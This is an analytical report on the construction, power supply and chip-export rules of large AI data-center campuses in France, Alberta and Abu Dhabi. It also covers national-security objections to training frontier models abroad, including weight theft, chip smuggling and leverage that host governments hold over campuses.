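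Fouju's developers held public meetings in October and November 2025, and a public inquiry followed in May 2026. The developers got their environmental permits on July 29 and a building permit on August 28, according to *Calendrier du projet Campus IA* (2026), a timeline from the local authority, Brie des Rivières et Châteaux. The timeline puts the start of work in September, about 15 months after crews began clearing the Abu Dhabi site. Archaeologists also had 15 hectares to excavate by the end of the year.

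The grid connection is moving faster than the fast track requires. In a January 2026 contract, the first under the new procedure, RTE (2026) promises 240 MW by the end of 2027 and 700 MW before the end of 2029. The design allows for 1,400 MW later, but no date is set. The construction group Eiffage has a contract worth more than €120 million for the campus's substation and shared infrastructure, according to Boursorama's *Eiffage obtient un contrat de 120 millions d'euros*.

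The first three data centers at Fouju should open in early 2028. This first stage will have 240 MW of site power, which supports about 192 MW of IT load at a PUE of 1.25, enough to run about 61,000 chips in VR200 racks. Mistral has secured up to 200 MW of computing capacity, which would take up the whole stage. Unlike most foreign sites, Fouju has a tenant that trains its own models and owns part of the campus. By the end of 2029 the site could have 560 MW of IT load, a quarter of what Microsoft plans for Fairwater in spring 2028. Even the full 1.4 GW of site power would support only about 1.1 GW of IT load, roughly what New Carlisle has now.

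Opponents have filed six legal appeals, according to Blot in *Réduire l'empreinte environnementale et climatique d'un méga centre de données*. Their objections include the loss of farmland and pollution from 613 backup generators, according to AFP's *En Seine-et-Marne, un gigantesque projet de centre de données*. An appeal doesn't stop the work unless a judge suspends the permit, but it can make lenders nervous.

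In June the owners announced a second site and a target of 3 GW across France, according to Gulf Today's *MGX, Mistral and Bpifrance scale Campus AI to 3GW across France* (2026). The expansion increases their total capacity but not Fouju's.

### The site Fluidstack left

In February 2025 Fluidstack, a British company that rents out AI chips, signed a memorandum with the French government for a 1 GW "AI supercomputer". Fluidstack planned to start operating a €10 billion first phase with close to 500,000 chips in 2026, according to DCD's *GPU cloud provider Fluidstack signs MoU for 1GW AI supercomputer in France*. By Epoch AI's cost figures, €10 billion would build and equip only a little over a quarter of a gigawatt.

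Fluidstack chose a site at Bosquel, north of Paris, but withdrew in March 2026 to concentrate on the United States, according to Baxtel's *Fluidstack*, an entry in a data-center directory. RTE could supply the site with up to 1.4 GW, one of Europe's largest grid connections. If Baxtel is right, Fluidstack gave up that connection to build in America, perhaps because its customers and financing were there.

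SoftBank and the French company Sesterce took over the site in June with a plan for 1 GW, according to Ashish (2026), *SoftBank Group and Sesterce Launch Joint Venture*. The project is part of SoftBank's plan for 3.1 GW at Bosquel, Dunkirk and Bouchain by 2031, which could later grow to 5 GW, according to The Decoder's *SoftBank plans 75 billion euro AI data center buildout in France*.

On November 10 SoftBank got fast-track status for a 1.3 GW French project, according to a wire report in Eastmoney's *软银在法国获得1.3吉瓦数据中心项目的快速通道地位* (2026). The report doesn't name the site, but 1.3 GW would match Bosquel if the gigawatt announced there is IT load. Three to four years from that date is late 2029 to late 2030. There is no public evidence that construction at Bosquel has started.

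### Alberta's limit

Alberta has a competitive electricity market with no single buyer, and its grid is small. By mid-2025, large customers had asked for more than 16 GW, compared with a peak load of about 12 GW, according to Mondaq's *Alberta faces a surge in AI data centre power demand*. That June the Alberta Electric System Operator (AESO), which runs the grid, capped new large loads at 1,200 MW in total for 2027 and 2028. Two projects took the full amount, and AESO lists their contracts as 970 MW for GLDC and 230 MW for Keephills, which belongs to the power company TransAlta.

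Later projects have to bring their own generation. A provincial regulation of June 9, 2026 put that policy into law, but the grid operator, AESO, still had to write the detailed rules, according to *Alberta's BYOG Framework* (2026) by the law firm Bennett Jones. AESO aimed to introduce them in August. Its September 8 update in *Phase 2A* (2026) still described this phase as exploring the necessary changes.

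The draft rules accept only thermal plants, which in Alberta mostly means gas. The Pembina Institute (2026), an environmental think tank, wants the grid operator to accept any mix of generation and flexible demand that performs well enough. Because the draft rules out sites powered mainly by wind and batteries, developers in a hurry have to compete with everyone else for gas turbines.

Meta's site in Sturgeon County, northeast of Edmonton, got both grid power and its own gas plant. The 970 MW of grid power went to a proposal by the pipeline company Pembina that The Logic linked to Meta, according to Connect CRE's *Alberta Needs More Electricity for Data Centres*. Meta later confirmed a 1 GW data center there, after the Alberta Utilities Commission approved a 1.8 GW gas plant. Pembina and its partners will spend about C$4.6 billion on the plant's first phase, according to MacPherson's *ICYMI*.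 Meta broke ground in July. The campus can start on grid power while the plant is being built, although the grid operator has acknowledged that such temporary supply will raise electricity bills.

In *AI Data Centres Invade Alberta*, Lennox (2026) objects to giving up farmland for the data center and says it should cost $13 billion. That would pay for the buildings but not for a gigawatt of chips, whether the figure is in Canadian or US dollars.

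Other projects have failed to get permission. The Alberta Utilities Commission, the provincial regulator, refused a gas plant for Synapse's planned data center because it was too close to homes, according to its *News release 2026-01* (2026). Rocky View County, next to Calgary, voted down another campus in September 2025, according to the Government of Alberta's *By the numbers*.

### Wonder Valley

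The investor and television personality Kevin O'Leary announced Wonder Valley in December 2024. His company, O'Leary Digital, wants to build 7.5 GW of gas-fired data centers on about 65 square kilometers south of Grande Prairie. At full load the site would use 65.7 TWh a year, compared with 90.3 TWh for all of Alberta in 2025, according to Head Topics' *O'Leary Digital Wonder Valley Faces Scrutiny Over Data Centre Policies*.

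- **Tenant:** none announced by October 2026, according to Heer (2026), in *Alberta's 'Wonder Valley' Is Still Just a Thought*, who quotes The Verge.
- **Turbines:** no publicly known order.
- **Permits:** no application to the local planning department by October, and none to the utilities commission for the power plant by June, according to factsmtr (2026), in *Alberta's Data-Centre Rush*.

The project has a conditional contract to buy its land, and crews have cleared part of the site. In April the province exempted the project from an environmental impact assessment but said it would need other assessments before getting permits, according to CBC News' *AI data centre proposed by Kevin O'Leary exempt from Alberta environmental impact* (2026). The Sturgeon Lake Cree Nation has filed three court challenges and asked the federal government to conduct its own assessment.

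O'Leary Digital first planned to start building in 2026 and open in 2027. Reevely (2025) reported in *The truth about Wonder Valley, Kevin O'Leary's data-centre dream* that a year after the announcement, the company hoped to start in late 2028. By spring 2026 the company's newsletter gave 2029 as the date, although in June the company still hoped to start in 2027, according to EnergyNow (2026).

Its chief executive, Paul Palandjian, told The Verge that he can't finance construction without a tenant, but that large cloud companies won't talk to a developer who can't offer power by mid-2028. Most of Wonder Valley's own dates for supplying power are later than that. The budget of C$70 billion (about US$50 billion) is also a problem. At Epoch AI's prices, it would pay for around 4 GW of data centers, excluding chips, leaving nothing for the power plants.

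### Compared with Abu Dhabi

The table compares the most advanced large site in each place. Meta's first date assumes that construction takes 18 to 24 months.

| | Stargate UAE | Fouju | Meta, Sturgeon County |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of work | June 2025 | September 2026 | July 2026 |
| First 200 MW | due December 2026, unconfirmed | early 2028 | first half of 2028 |
| Firm power | about 1 GW now | 240 MW by end of 2027, 700 MW by end of 2029 | 970 MW from the grid, then a 1.8 GW gas plant |
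| Power cost, US cents per kWh | 2–6 | 7 before grid charges | 4–5 |

Abu Dhabi is more than a year ahead of the other two, mainly because construction started within weeks of the announcement. If Fouju's first phase takes 1.4 times as long as planned, the middle ratio, counting from its grid contract, it will open around the end of 2028.

The Alberta cost is based on gas at $2 per million British thermal units and a plant at $3.6 billion per gigawatt, the price of the plant SoftBank plans in Ohio. French power costs a cent or two more than the Gulf's round-the-clock solar power, a difference that is unlikely to decide where a company trains its models.

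War could damage a finished campus in Abu Dhabi, but in France and Alberta the greater political risk is that courts, regulators or voters stop a campus before it opens. France elects a new president in spring 2027, and Emmanuel Macron, who championed these projects, can't run again. Mistral wants the country to reserve its nuclear power for European companies, according to *France's energy advantage is its AI edge, if it keeps it* (Stan, 2026). That policy would help Fouju but could leave SoftBank's larger sites without the American tenants most able to fill them.

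Alberta could match Stargate UAE's 1 GW, and Meta trains its own models. However, Meta plans 1.6 GW of IT load at Hyperion in Louisiana by 2028, so its largest training run would more likely happen there.

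## US export rules for the chips

A US company can ship 100,000 Nvidia chips to Norway without an export license. Since July 2026, eight named American companies, including OpenAI, can do the same in the UAE. Humain in Saudi Arabia still needs a license, and G42, which probably owns the chips at Stargate UAE, has access without a license only until April 6, 2027. The rules have changed several times in three years, and a future president could quickly change them again.

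### How the license requirement reached the Gulf

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which exports need a license based on the item, the destination, the user and the purpose. Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, but the rules still cover them because making them requires American technology.

BIS classifies an AI chip mainly by its total processing performance (TPP). This is the number of operations the chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second:

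1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800 TPP

The most tightly controlled category starts at a total processing performance of 4,800, which includes any chip worth buying for a frontier training run. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls these chips and the servers that contain them "advanced computing items".

BIS also sorts countries into groups. Group A:5 consists of close partners such as Norway, France and Canada. Group D:4 covers countries where the US government worries about missile technology, including Saudi Arabia, Qatar and, until July 2026, the UAE. China is in D:5, the group for countries under a US arms embargo.

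The license requirement for the Gulf dates from 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales of the best chips to China in 2022, and its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the restrictions to the Gulf states and other countries in group D:4, mainly to stop chips from reaching China through other countries.

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued a much broader rule, known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It divided the world into three tiers, as Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026) describes. Norway and 17 other allies were in the top tier and faced few limits. The UAE and Saudi Arabia were in the middle tier, where each country could import 790 million TPP through 2027:

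790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 H100s

The first two buildings in Abu Dhabi should hold the equivalent of 253,000 H100s, five times the cap for the whole country. Large cloud companies could apply to exceed the cap, but an American company with that approval could keep no more than 7% of its AI computing in any one middle-tier country, so its largest training run would almost certainly have stayed elsewhere.

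The caps never took effect. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told BIS not to enforce it, according to the law firm Covington (2026). That same week the United States and the UAE agreed on a framework for AI cooperation and unveiled the Abu Dhabi campus. News reports at the time put the UAE's import limit at 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42.

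The first large approvals for Gulf companies came six months later. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips each, provided they met strict security and reporting requirements.

### What the quotas mean in megawatts

Rack power is about 1.94 kW per chip for the GB300 and 3.13 kW for the VR200. The table uses these figures to convert the reported quotas into power, excluding other IT equipment and cooling.

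| Quota | Chips | In GB300 racks | In VR200 racks |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 authorization, one each for G42 and Humain | 35,000 | 68 MW | 109 MW |
| G42's reported share of the UAE limit | 100,000 a year | 194 MW | 313 MW |
| The whole reported UAE limit | 500,000 a year | 972 MW | 1,563 MW |

The last column applies only if every chip counts as one toward the quota, regardless of its power. The November authorizations set the quota in GB300 equivalents, so a more powerful chip presumably uses more of it. Humain's plan with Nvidia is for about 6,000 B300s and 21,000 Vera Rubin chips. If each Vera Rubin chip counts as two GB300s and each B300 as one, the plan needs a quota of about 48,000, but Humain has 35,000.

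Even 35,000 GB300s make a large training cluster. They equal roughly 100,000 H100s by Epoch AI's conversion for the first two Abu Dhabi buildings, about what xAI used for Grok 4. A record-size campus would need far more chips, about 720,000 in VR200 racks to match the IT load that Microsoft plans for Fairwater in spring 2028. Importing that many would take nearly a year and a half at the reported limit for the whole UAE, or more than seven years at G42's share.

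### The July 2026 rule

On July 10, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved the UAE from the D country groups to Country Group A:5. Semafor notes that no other Middle Eastern country, including Israel, has this status. Before the move, the UAE had carried out dozens of airstrikes against Iran and intercepted hundreds of missiles, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*.

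Countries in A:5 can normally import AI chips without a license. The UAE can't, because BIS wrote an exception for it. Under the rule, which appears as the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, an exporter still needs a license to send advanced computing items to the UAE unless the company that finally receives them and everyone who will use them are on a list of approved entities. The list, Supplement No. 8, has three parts:

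| Approved entities | Chips without a license | Other sensitive goods without a license | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the armed forces | yes | yes | no date |
| G42 (including G42 Cloud Technology) and its cloud company Core42 | yes | no | April 6, 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | yes | yes | no date |

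The "other sensitive goods" come under an exception called Strategic Trade Authorization, which for a data center covers items such as thermal cameras for guarding the site. G42 doesn't qualify for this exception, as the law firm Steptoe (2026) points out, so it may need a license for the cameras but not for the chips.

State-owned companies don't count as government agencies under the rule, which matters in a country where the state owns so much. MGX, the Abu Dhabi fund that co-owns the Fouju campus, isn't on the list either. BIS intends to look favorably on license applications that involve MGX, but exporters still have to file them.

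Anthropic isn't on the list, although it trains frontier models and leases computing from Amazon. It can apply to join, as can any other company in the UAE. The Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the national security adviser, and BIS then has five days to tell the applicant.

The rule sets no limit on the number of chips, so G42's reported limit of 100,000 a year may no longer apply. Or the limit could still apply under the 2025 framework, since BIS describes the new rule as consistent with that agreement. Hdeel Abdelhady, a lawyer quoted in EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026), says outsiders don't know all the terms of the US-UAE agreements or how they are linked.

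### Chinese customers

Controls on who uses the chips and for what still apply after approval under the July rule. The most important concerns China. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated May 31, confirms that a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another D:5 country needs a license for these chips wherever it operates. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Norway therefore needs a license to import chips that an American company there can import freely.

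That still let Chinese companies rent chips owned by others. BIS closed much of this gap with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), an exporter now needs a license if it knows that a data center will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing to a company from China or another D:5 country. That limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), or 0.3% of the computing capacity of the first two Abu Dhabi buildings.

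The limit still applies when the computing is split between sites that work as one pool. The rule also covers a non-Chinese customer that trains models for a Chinese company, so using a middleman doesn't avoid it.

The exporter has to keep records of how the data center screens its customers and whether Chinese owners control any of them. If the data center won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knows about a prohibited use. The control can also apply to chips already installed if the data center later rents them to a Chinese company, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Operators that already have such customers must get a license within 90 days, by mid-February 2027.

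A campus with one American tenant that trains its own models can pass these checks easily, but a campus that rents computing to hundreds of companies across the Middle East and Asia must do much more work to pass them. The rule therefore slightly favors frontier training over the regional cloud business that the UAE and its partners advertised.

The November rule also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on exports of model weights. In the July rule, BIS had based the UAE's license requirement for the most powerful chips on text that the diffusion rule added to the regulations, so removing that text would have removed the requirement. BIS therefore wrote a new requirement for the UAE, again with an exception for approved entities.

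### Four shipments of 100,000 chips

How long US export rules would delay a shipment of 100,000 Nvidia GB300 chips depends on who will receive them and where.

**OpenAI in Abu Dhabi.** OpenAI is on the approved list, so it needs no license. However, *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026) emphasizes that every end user has to be on the list, not just the buyer. Oracle, which will help operate the equipment, qualifies. Khazna, which runs the buildings, isn't listed by name, and the rule extends approval to subsidiaries only for the American companies. As a landlord, Khazna probably doesn't count as a user of the chips, but OpenAI's lawyers would want to confirm that.

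If G42 owns the chips, it could no longer receive them after April 6 without a new approval. OpenAI or Oracle could take delivery instead while G42 paid, because the buyer doesn't have to be on the list. This would probably be legal, but it would change who controls the chips, and G42 might want a different return on its money.

G42 can receive the chips today without a license, but it has little room for them because 100,000 GB300s would more than fill the first two buildings at Stargate UAE. Stockpiling more before the April 6 deadline would mean leaving billions of dollars' worth of chips in a warehouse while they became outdated. After that date, G42 would have to wait about five weeks for BIS to renew its approval, or months for an ordinary license if BIS refused.

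Saudi Arabia is still in D:4 and has no list of approved entities, so Humain needs a license. Its November 2025 authorization covers about a third of the shipment, if Humain hasn't used any of it yet, and it needs a new one for the other 65,000 chips. The Wall Street Journal reported that American companies that wanted to send chips to the UAE before July faced a process that could take months and often ran late. Humain should expect the same. Three to nine months is a reasonable guess, and BIS could also refuse the license.

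Humain can't avoid the license requirement by serving American customers, because the requirement depends on the chips' destination. Amazon needs a license for the AI chips it plans to install in Riyadh, and so does xAI for its planned 500 MW. In this respect, Saudi Arabia is harder to supply than Malaysia or Brazil. The November rule added a license requirement for Malaysia, Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, but it exempts companies with US headquarters if they report every month, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

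Norway is in Country Group A:5 without the exception that applies to the UAE, so a US company such as Microsoft can ship the chips to Narvik without a license. It still has to make sure that no Chinese company will rent more than the permitted amount of computing. The same rules apply in France, Canada, Sweden and Iceland.

| Shipment of 100,000 chips | License needed in December 2026 | Main condition | Likely delay from export rules |
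|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Abu Dhabi | no | every end user on the approved list | none |
| G42, Abu Dhabi | no, until April 6, 2027 | become a US company or reapply | none now, then five weeks to several months |
| Humain, Saudi Arabia | yes | security and reporting duties | three to nine months, if approved |
| US firm, Norway | no | customer checks | none |

The country in this group that is easiest to ship chips to has stopped reserving grid capacity for new data centers. In Abu Dhabi, OpenAI now has power for a first gigawatt and permission to import chips, and no other site in the Gulf has both. Saudi Arabia has a larger grid, but developers there have to order chips without knowing when, or whether, they can be shipped.

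### Will G42 become American?

In the preamble to the July rule, BIS gives G42 and Core42 until April 6, 2027, to "become U.S. companies". If they don't, they must apply to keep their approved status. The binding text is stricter. It makes the approval expire automatically on that date unless BIS gives notice otherwise, and it doesn't mention becoming a US company. On a literal reading, G42 would still need BIS to act even if it became a US company before the deadline.

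BIS hasn't defined "US company" for this purpose, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). Export-control specialists told EnterpriseAM that they had never seen such a condition. They could imagine several ways to meet it, from incorporating in an American state to selling a majority of the company. G42 might also be able to put its most sensitive businesses into a separate unit under American control, with its own board.

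Emirati officials have indicated that they plan for American investors to own most of G42, according to the Wall Street Journal's sources. Bloomberg reported in September that G42 had held talks about selling a majority stake, according to CoinGape's *UAE's Top AI Firm G42 Considers Selling Majority Stake to US Companies*. Microsoft already has a minority stake and a board seat, and the American private equity firm Silver Lake is also an investor. By early November G42 had announced no deal and said only that it had substantial ties to the United States and kept its options under review.

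Selling G42 to American owners would hurt the UAE in ways the sale price doesn't reflect. G42 sells "sovereign AI", which lets a foreign government run its systems on G42's computers and keep legal control over its data. American courts can order a US company to hand over data stored anywhere in the world. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that American ownership would "fatally compromise" that offer. Sheikh Tahnoon would also lose control of the company he has built into the country's AI champion.

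The deadline may have more to do with bargaining than with ownership. According to EnterpriseAM, Washington may want a checkpoint in case technology leaks to China, something to trade against the UAE's promised $1.4 trillion of investment in the United States, or a stake in G42 like the one it took in Intel. An extension in exchange for a further concession would fit any of these motives. It also seems more likely than a sudden cutoff, because Abu Dhabi is an investor in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and the US military needs its bases there.

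OpenAI and Oracle have their own approvals with no expiry date, so G42's status matters less for an OpenAI training run than headlines suggest. But G42 pays for much of the site, and banks and suppliers may hesitate to commit to the next 800 MW until they know what happens in April.

### The price of access

When BIS announced the July rule, it also said that the UAE had reaffirmed its investment commitments, including matching investments in American AI infrastructure (BIS, *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE*, 2026). In May 2025, the White House had said that matching meant the UAE would invest in, build or finance US data centers at least as large and as powerful as those it builds at home.

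Matching all 5 GW with data centers in the United States would cost another $190 billion at Epoch AI's prices. The UAE wouldn't have to provide all of it if financing part of a project counts toward the match.

The UAE's matching investment in the United States makes it harder for Abu Dhabi to get ahead of the US. Every gigawatt of Emirati capacity should bring at least a gigawatt of new American capacity, which competes for the same chips and turbines and gives the same tenants a place to train in the US. The UAE could still end up with the largest single campus, because it can spread its American investment over several sites.

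The security conditions are less public. Morgan Lewis reports that Emirati companies set up compliance systems for their earlier authorizations to meet American requirements on physical security, cybersecurity and chip diversion. The firm expects BIS to hold other companies in the region to similar standards. BIS also keeps an export control officer in the UAE who works with the local authorities. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, argues that the new status will strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*).

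G42 had started to meet American demands on China well before that. In 2024 it removed equipment made by the Chinese manufacturer Huawei and gave up its stake in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Returning to Chinese suppliers would now put its chip supply at risk, so the UAE is in effect committed to American technology for as long as it wants to host American AI.

### How easily the rules could change

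BIS can change these rules without first publishing a proposal and considering comments, because export-control rules are exempt from that usual US requirement. The July rule took effect on the day BIS announced it, four days before its formal publication. The November rule is already in force, though BIS is accepting comments on it until January 19, 2027.

A later administration could therefore remove OpenAI from the list, or put the whole UAE back in D:4, as fast as this one added OpenAI and took the UAE out. It could also change the policy without changing the text, since the AI Diffusion Rule stayed on the books for 18 months while BIS ignored it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, issued a decision on this policy that added to the confusion, but it can't force BIS to enforce anything, Holland & Knight (2026) notes.

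The rules could also tighten for countries they don't currently target. The November rule lets the Secretary of Commerce add destinations to the list that includes Malaysia and Brazil, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). Norway and France are unlikely additions, since BIS chose countries where it sees a high risk that chips will end up in China. The rules could instead loosen. Morgan Lewis expects the UAE's arrangement to become the template for other Gulf countries, which would benefit Saudi Arabia most.

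The Chip Security Act, as introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location. This would add little delay for an honest buyer in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh, and might make licenses easier to get. The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers serve American customers before selling to countries of concern, mainly China, but Congress left it out of the annual defense bill in December 2025. A similar rule covering the Gulf would harm a campus there much more than location verification would, because frontier chips are scarce.

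Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by January 3, 2027, lapses, and its supporters would have to reintroduce it. They have a reason to do so after the July rule, since some Democrats object to the business ties between Sheikh Tahnoon and the Trump family. A bill to restrict exports to the UAE would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses, so a serious reversal is more likely after the next president takes office on January 20, 2029.

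By then a campus that opened in mid-2028 would have its first chips, and a new export ban wouldn't switch them off. The developer could finish a run in progress but would have trouble getting spare parts and, more importantly, the next generation of chips. A campus that missed one generation could no longer compete for the largest run. Its owner would still have halls and power plants that take decades to pay off, but would have to use them for older chips, smaller jobs or hardware from China.

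## Objections to training frontier models outside the United States

On November 20, 2026, Donald Trump said that American companies building data centers abroad would face "a tremendous tax". Four months earlier, his administration had let eight of those companies send AI chips to the UAE without a license. Trump admitted that he hadn't yet told his officials about the tax, according to Mollman (2026) in *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*.

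Some objections to foreign campuses apply to any data center full of American chips, while others apply mainly to frontier training. In *Global Compute and National Security*, a report for the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Egan (2025) argues that American companies should sell less-advanced computing around the world but keep frontier training in the United States and its closest allies.

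### Stolen weights

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the result of all the spending on chips, data and research. A RAND report on securing model weights (2024) points out that the thief then needs little more than enough chips to run the model. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, while running it cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments).

RAND defines five security levels by the strongest attacker a developer could probably stop:

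| Security level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| SL1 | amateurs |
| SL2 | professionals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | cybercrime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | ordinary operations by the leading state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | those agencies' top-priority operations |

The work behind these levels identified 38 ways to steal weights, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*. Training abroad makes some of them easier, because employees of the host country's companies work inside the data center. At the Abu Dhabi campus, Khazna's staff run the halls, and the UAE's national security adviser controls Khazna's parent company, G42. According to Hindustan Times, Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told the Wall Street Journal that the UAE had been a great partner against Iran but hadn't necessarily shown it could keep a data center secure.

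Operators can make model weights harder to steal by limiting how fast data can leave the site. RAND notes that frontier models take up terabytes, which makes copying them easier to detect or prevent. Copying a 5-terabyte model takes 46 days if the operator limits outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second, compared with 11 hours over an unrestricted gigabit line. A speed limit doesn't stop someone from carrying out a disk, so the operator also has to encrypt the weights and keep the keys away from the landlord's staff.

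American sites are vulnerable too. Some developers still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, according to *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI. The first detailed standard for a data center that could withstand a top-priority state operation, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, dates only from 2026. The location of the chips also does little to protect the ideas behind a model. These are much harder to contain than weights, according to a later RAND report, because they are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads.

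A developer has to defend against Chinese and Russian spies in both Texas and Abu Dhabi, but in Abu Dhabi it also has to trust the host country. Trusting the host is easier in Norway or Canada, which are NATO allies whose intelligence services share secrets with Washington. In France, the main tenant at the Fouju campus is Mistral, a French company, so most of the model weights there wouldn't be American.

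### Chips and computing for China

Smugglers brought roughly 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, according to an estimate Egan cites. One shipment that journalists uncovered was worth almost twice the $57 million a year that BIS had for enforcement. BIS lost staff and $20 million of its budget in 2025, according to the American Security Project, a Washington think tank.

Chips are hard to steal from a large training campus. A thousand missing GB300s would leave 14 racks empty and cut the site's power use by about 2 MW, which an American operator would notice within minutes. Smuggling is easier when chips go to small resellers and nobody checks on them afterward.

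Exporters could also check the chips' location remotely. A trusted server sends a chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a key built into its hardware, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond. If a server in Abu Dhabi gets the reply within 2 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 km away. The nearest part of China is about 2,400 km from Abu Dhabi, so a reply from there would take at least 16 milliseconds. Egan supports this kind of check but says it needs more development and testing. The New Lines Institute, another Washington think tank, suggests writing chip trackers into the US-UAE agreements and using the UAE's own export controls on sensitive goods.

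Between December 2025 and May 2026, the US government approved more than six times as many advanced AI chips for Chinese companies as smugglers are thought to have delivered to China in 2024. Commerce Department records released by a House committee show that it approved 879,868 chips, according to RadarOnline's *Republican Congressman Sounds Alarm Over Trump's Nvidia Chip Sales* (2026). Some of those chips may not have reached China, and Nvidia says it has stopped shipping the H200, one of the models involved.

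Renting chips is harder to detect than smuggling them because the chips never move. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) argued that the July rule had removed the limits on Chinese access to computing in the UAE, since those limits were conditions of export licenses that companies no longer needed. BIS has since closed much of that gap with its November rule on remote access, but a future administration could drop a BIS rule much more easily than a law. The Remote Access Security Act, which would put such controls into law, passed the House in January but had stalled in the Senate as of late November, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Wants To Ban Us Firms From Building Overseas Data Centres* (2026).

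The remaining doubt is about the UAE's intentions. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for American technology, according to Reuters. But when G42 gave up its Chinese investments, they reportedly went to another fund that Sheikh Tahnoon, the national security adviser, also controls, Egan writes. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions* reports that Emirati officials said they were "decoupling" from China in AI while trying to keep broader economic ties. Supporters of the American deals reply that American involvement changes Emirati behavior. White House officials credited Microsoft's investment in G42 with pushing the company to unwind its ties with Huawei, according to War on the Rocks.

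Outsiders can't judge how well the safeguards work because the Commerce Department hasn't published the security requirements it set for G42 and Humain. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) favors building in the Gulf but recommends publishing the requirements so that companies know what they have to build. The American Security Project also asks for clear requirements.

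### What a host could do with a campus it controls

Critics also worry that the United States could come to depend on the countries hosting its campuses. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* predicts "asymmetric interdependence", in which Washington relies on the Gulf to expand AI quickly and the Gulf relies on American technology. Just Security argues that the July rule will increase the UAE's influence over American AI policy. Egan asks what would happen if the UAE overtook the United States in computing and no longer needed American partners.

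Abu Dhabi's government could pressure a tenant because it sets electricity prices, owns the grid and controls the landlord through G42. It could threaten to raise those prices, cut the power or keep the equipment. A developer with no other site for training its frontier model would have to take such a threat seriously.

But the developer could limit the damage by sending copies of the unfinished model home. A saved state of 20 terabytes takes about 27 minutes to send over a 100-gigabit-per-second line. If Abu Dhabi cut the power, the developer could resume the run elsewhere, provided it had enough chips there. The host could therefore set a developer back by months but probably couldn't withhold the model.

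The United States can retaliate by withholding future chips. No rival matches Nvidia's current Blackwell chips for training, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test* (2026). AMD's and Qualcomm's chips need the same US approvals, and much of the software in the Gulf is American too. The UAE also has large investments in American AI companies and depends on American military protection.

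A power cut stops a campus immediately, while a chip ban takes a year or two to make its hardware uncompetitive. A government might therefore accept the ban if it believed that a single training run would decide who leads in AI. Otherwise, seizing a campus would be a bad deal for Abu Dhabi. G42 probably owns the chips already, so the government would gain control of its own company's equipment and lose the tenant who pays for it.

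The threat is also small while the campus has only 200 MW. It would be greater at 5 GW, so Egan wants safeguards that keep the Gulf states from overtaking the United States.

Friendly democracies can also put pressure on data centers, as Hydro-Québec is trying to do with its price increase. But a judge struck down two decrees supporting that increase, and a tenant in Abu Dhabi could hardly count on a local court to overrule the government. In France, an American tenant would be less secure if the government adopted Mistral's proposal to reserve nuclear power for European companies.

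### Would a foreign campus replace an American one?

LCRS Politica's *Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East* argues that every chip sold to the Gulf is one an American company can't buy. According to the essay, limiting sales to American companies wouldn't solve the problem, because once one developer used cheap Gulf energy and money, its competitors would feel they had to follow. An industry the administration had promised to build at home would then move abroad. Some in Washington had the same worry when Trump announced the first Gulf deals, according to Axios' *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home* (2025). A group of Democratic lawmakers said the agreements put "the Gulf first", AiNews reported.

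Whether foreign campuses take computing capacity away from the United States depends on whether chips or power is scarcer. If American sites have power for every chip Nvidia can make, each rack installed in Abu Dhabi leaves one fewer for sites such as those in Texas. If chips would otherwise sit unused until a grid connection was ready, the foreign site adds to the total computing that American companies can use. The Middle East Institute takes the second view and argues that the United States has to build overseas to stay ahead of China in total computing.

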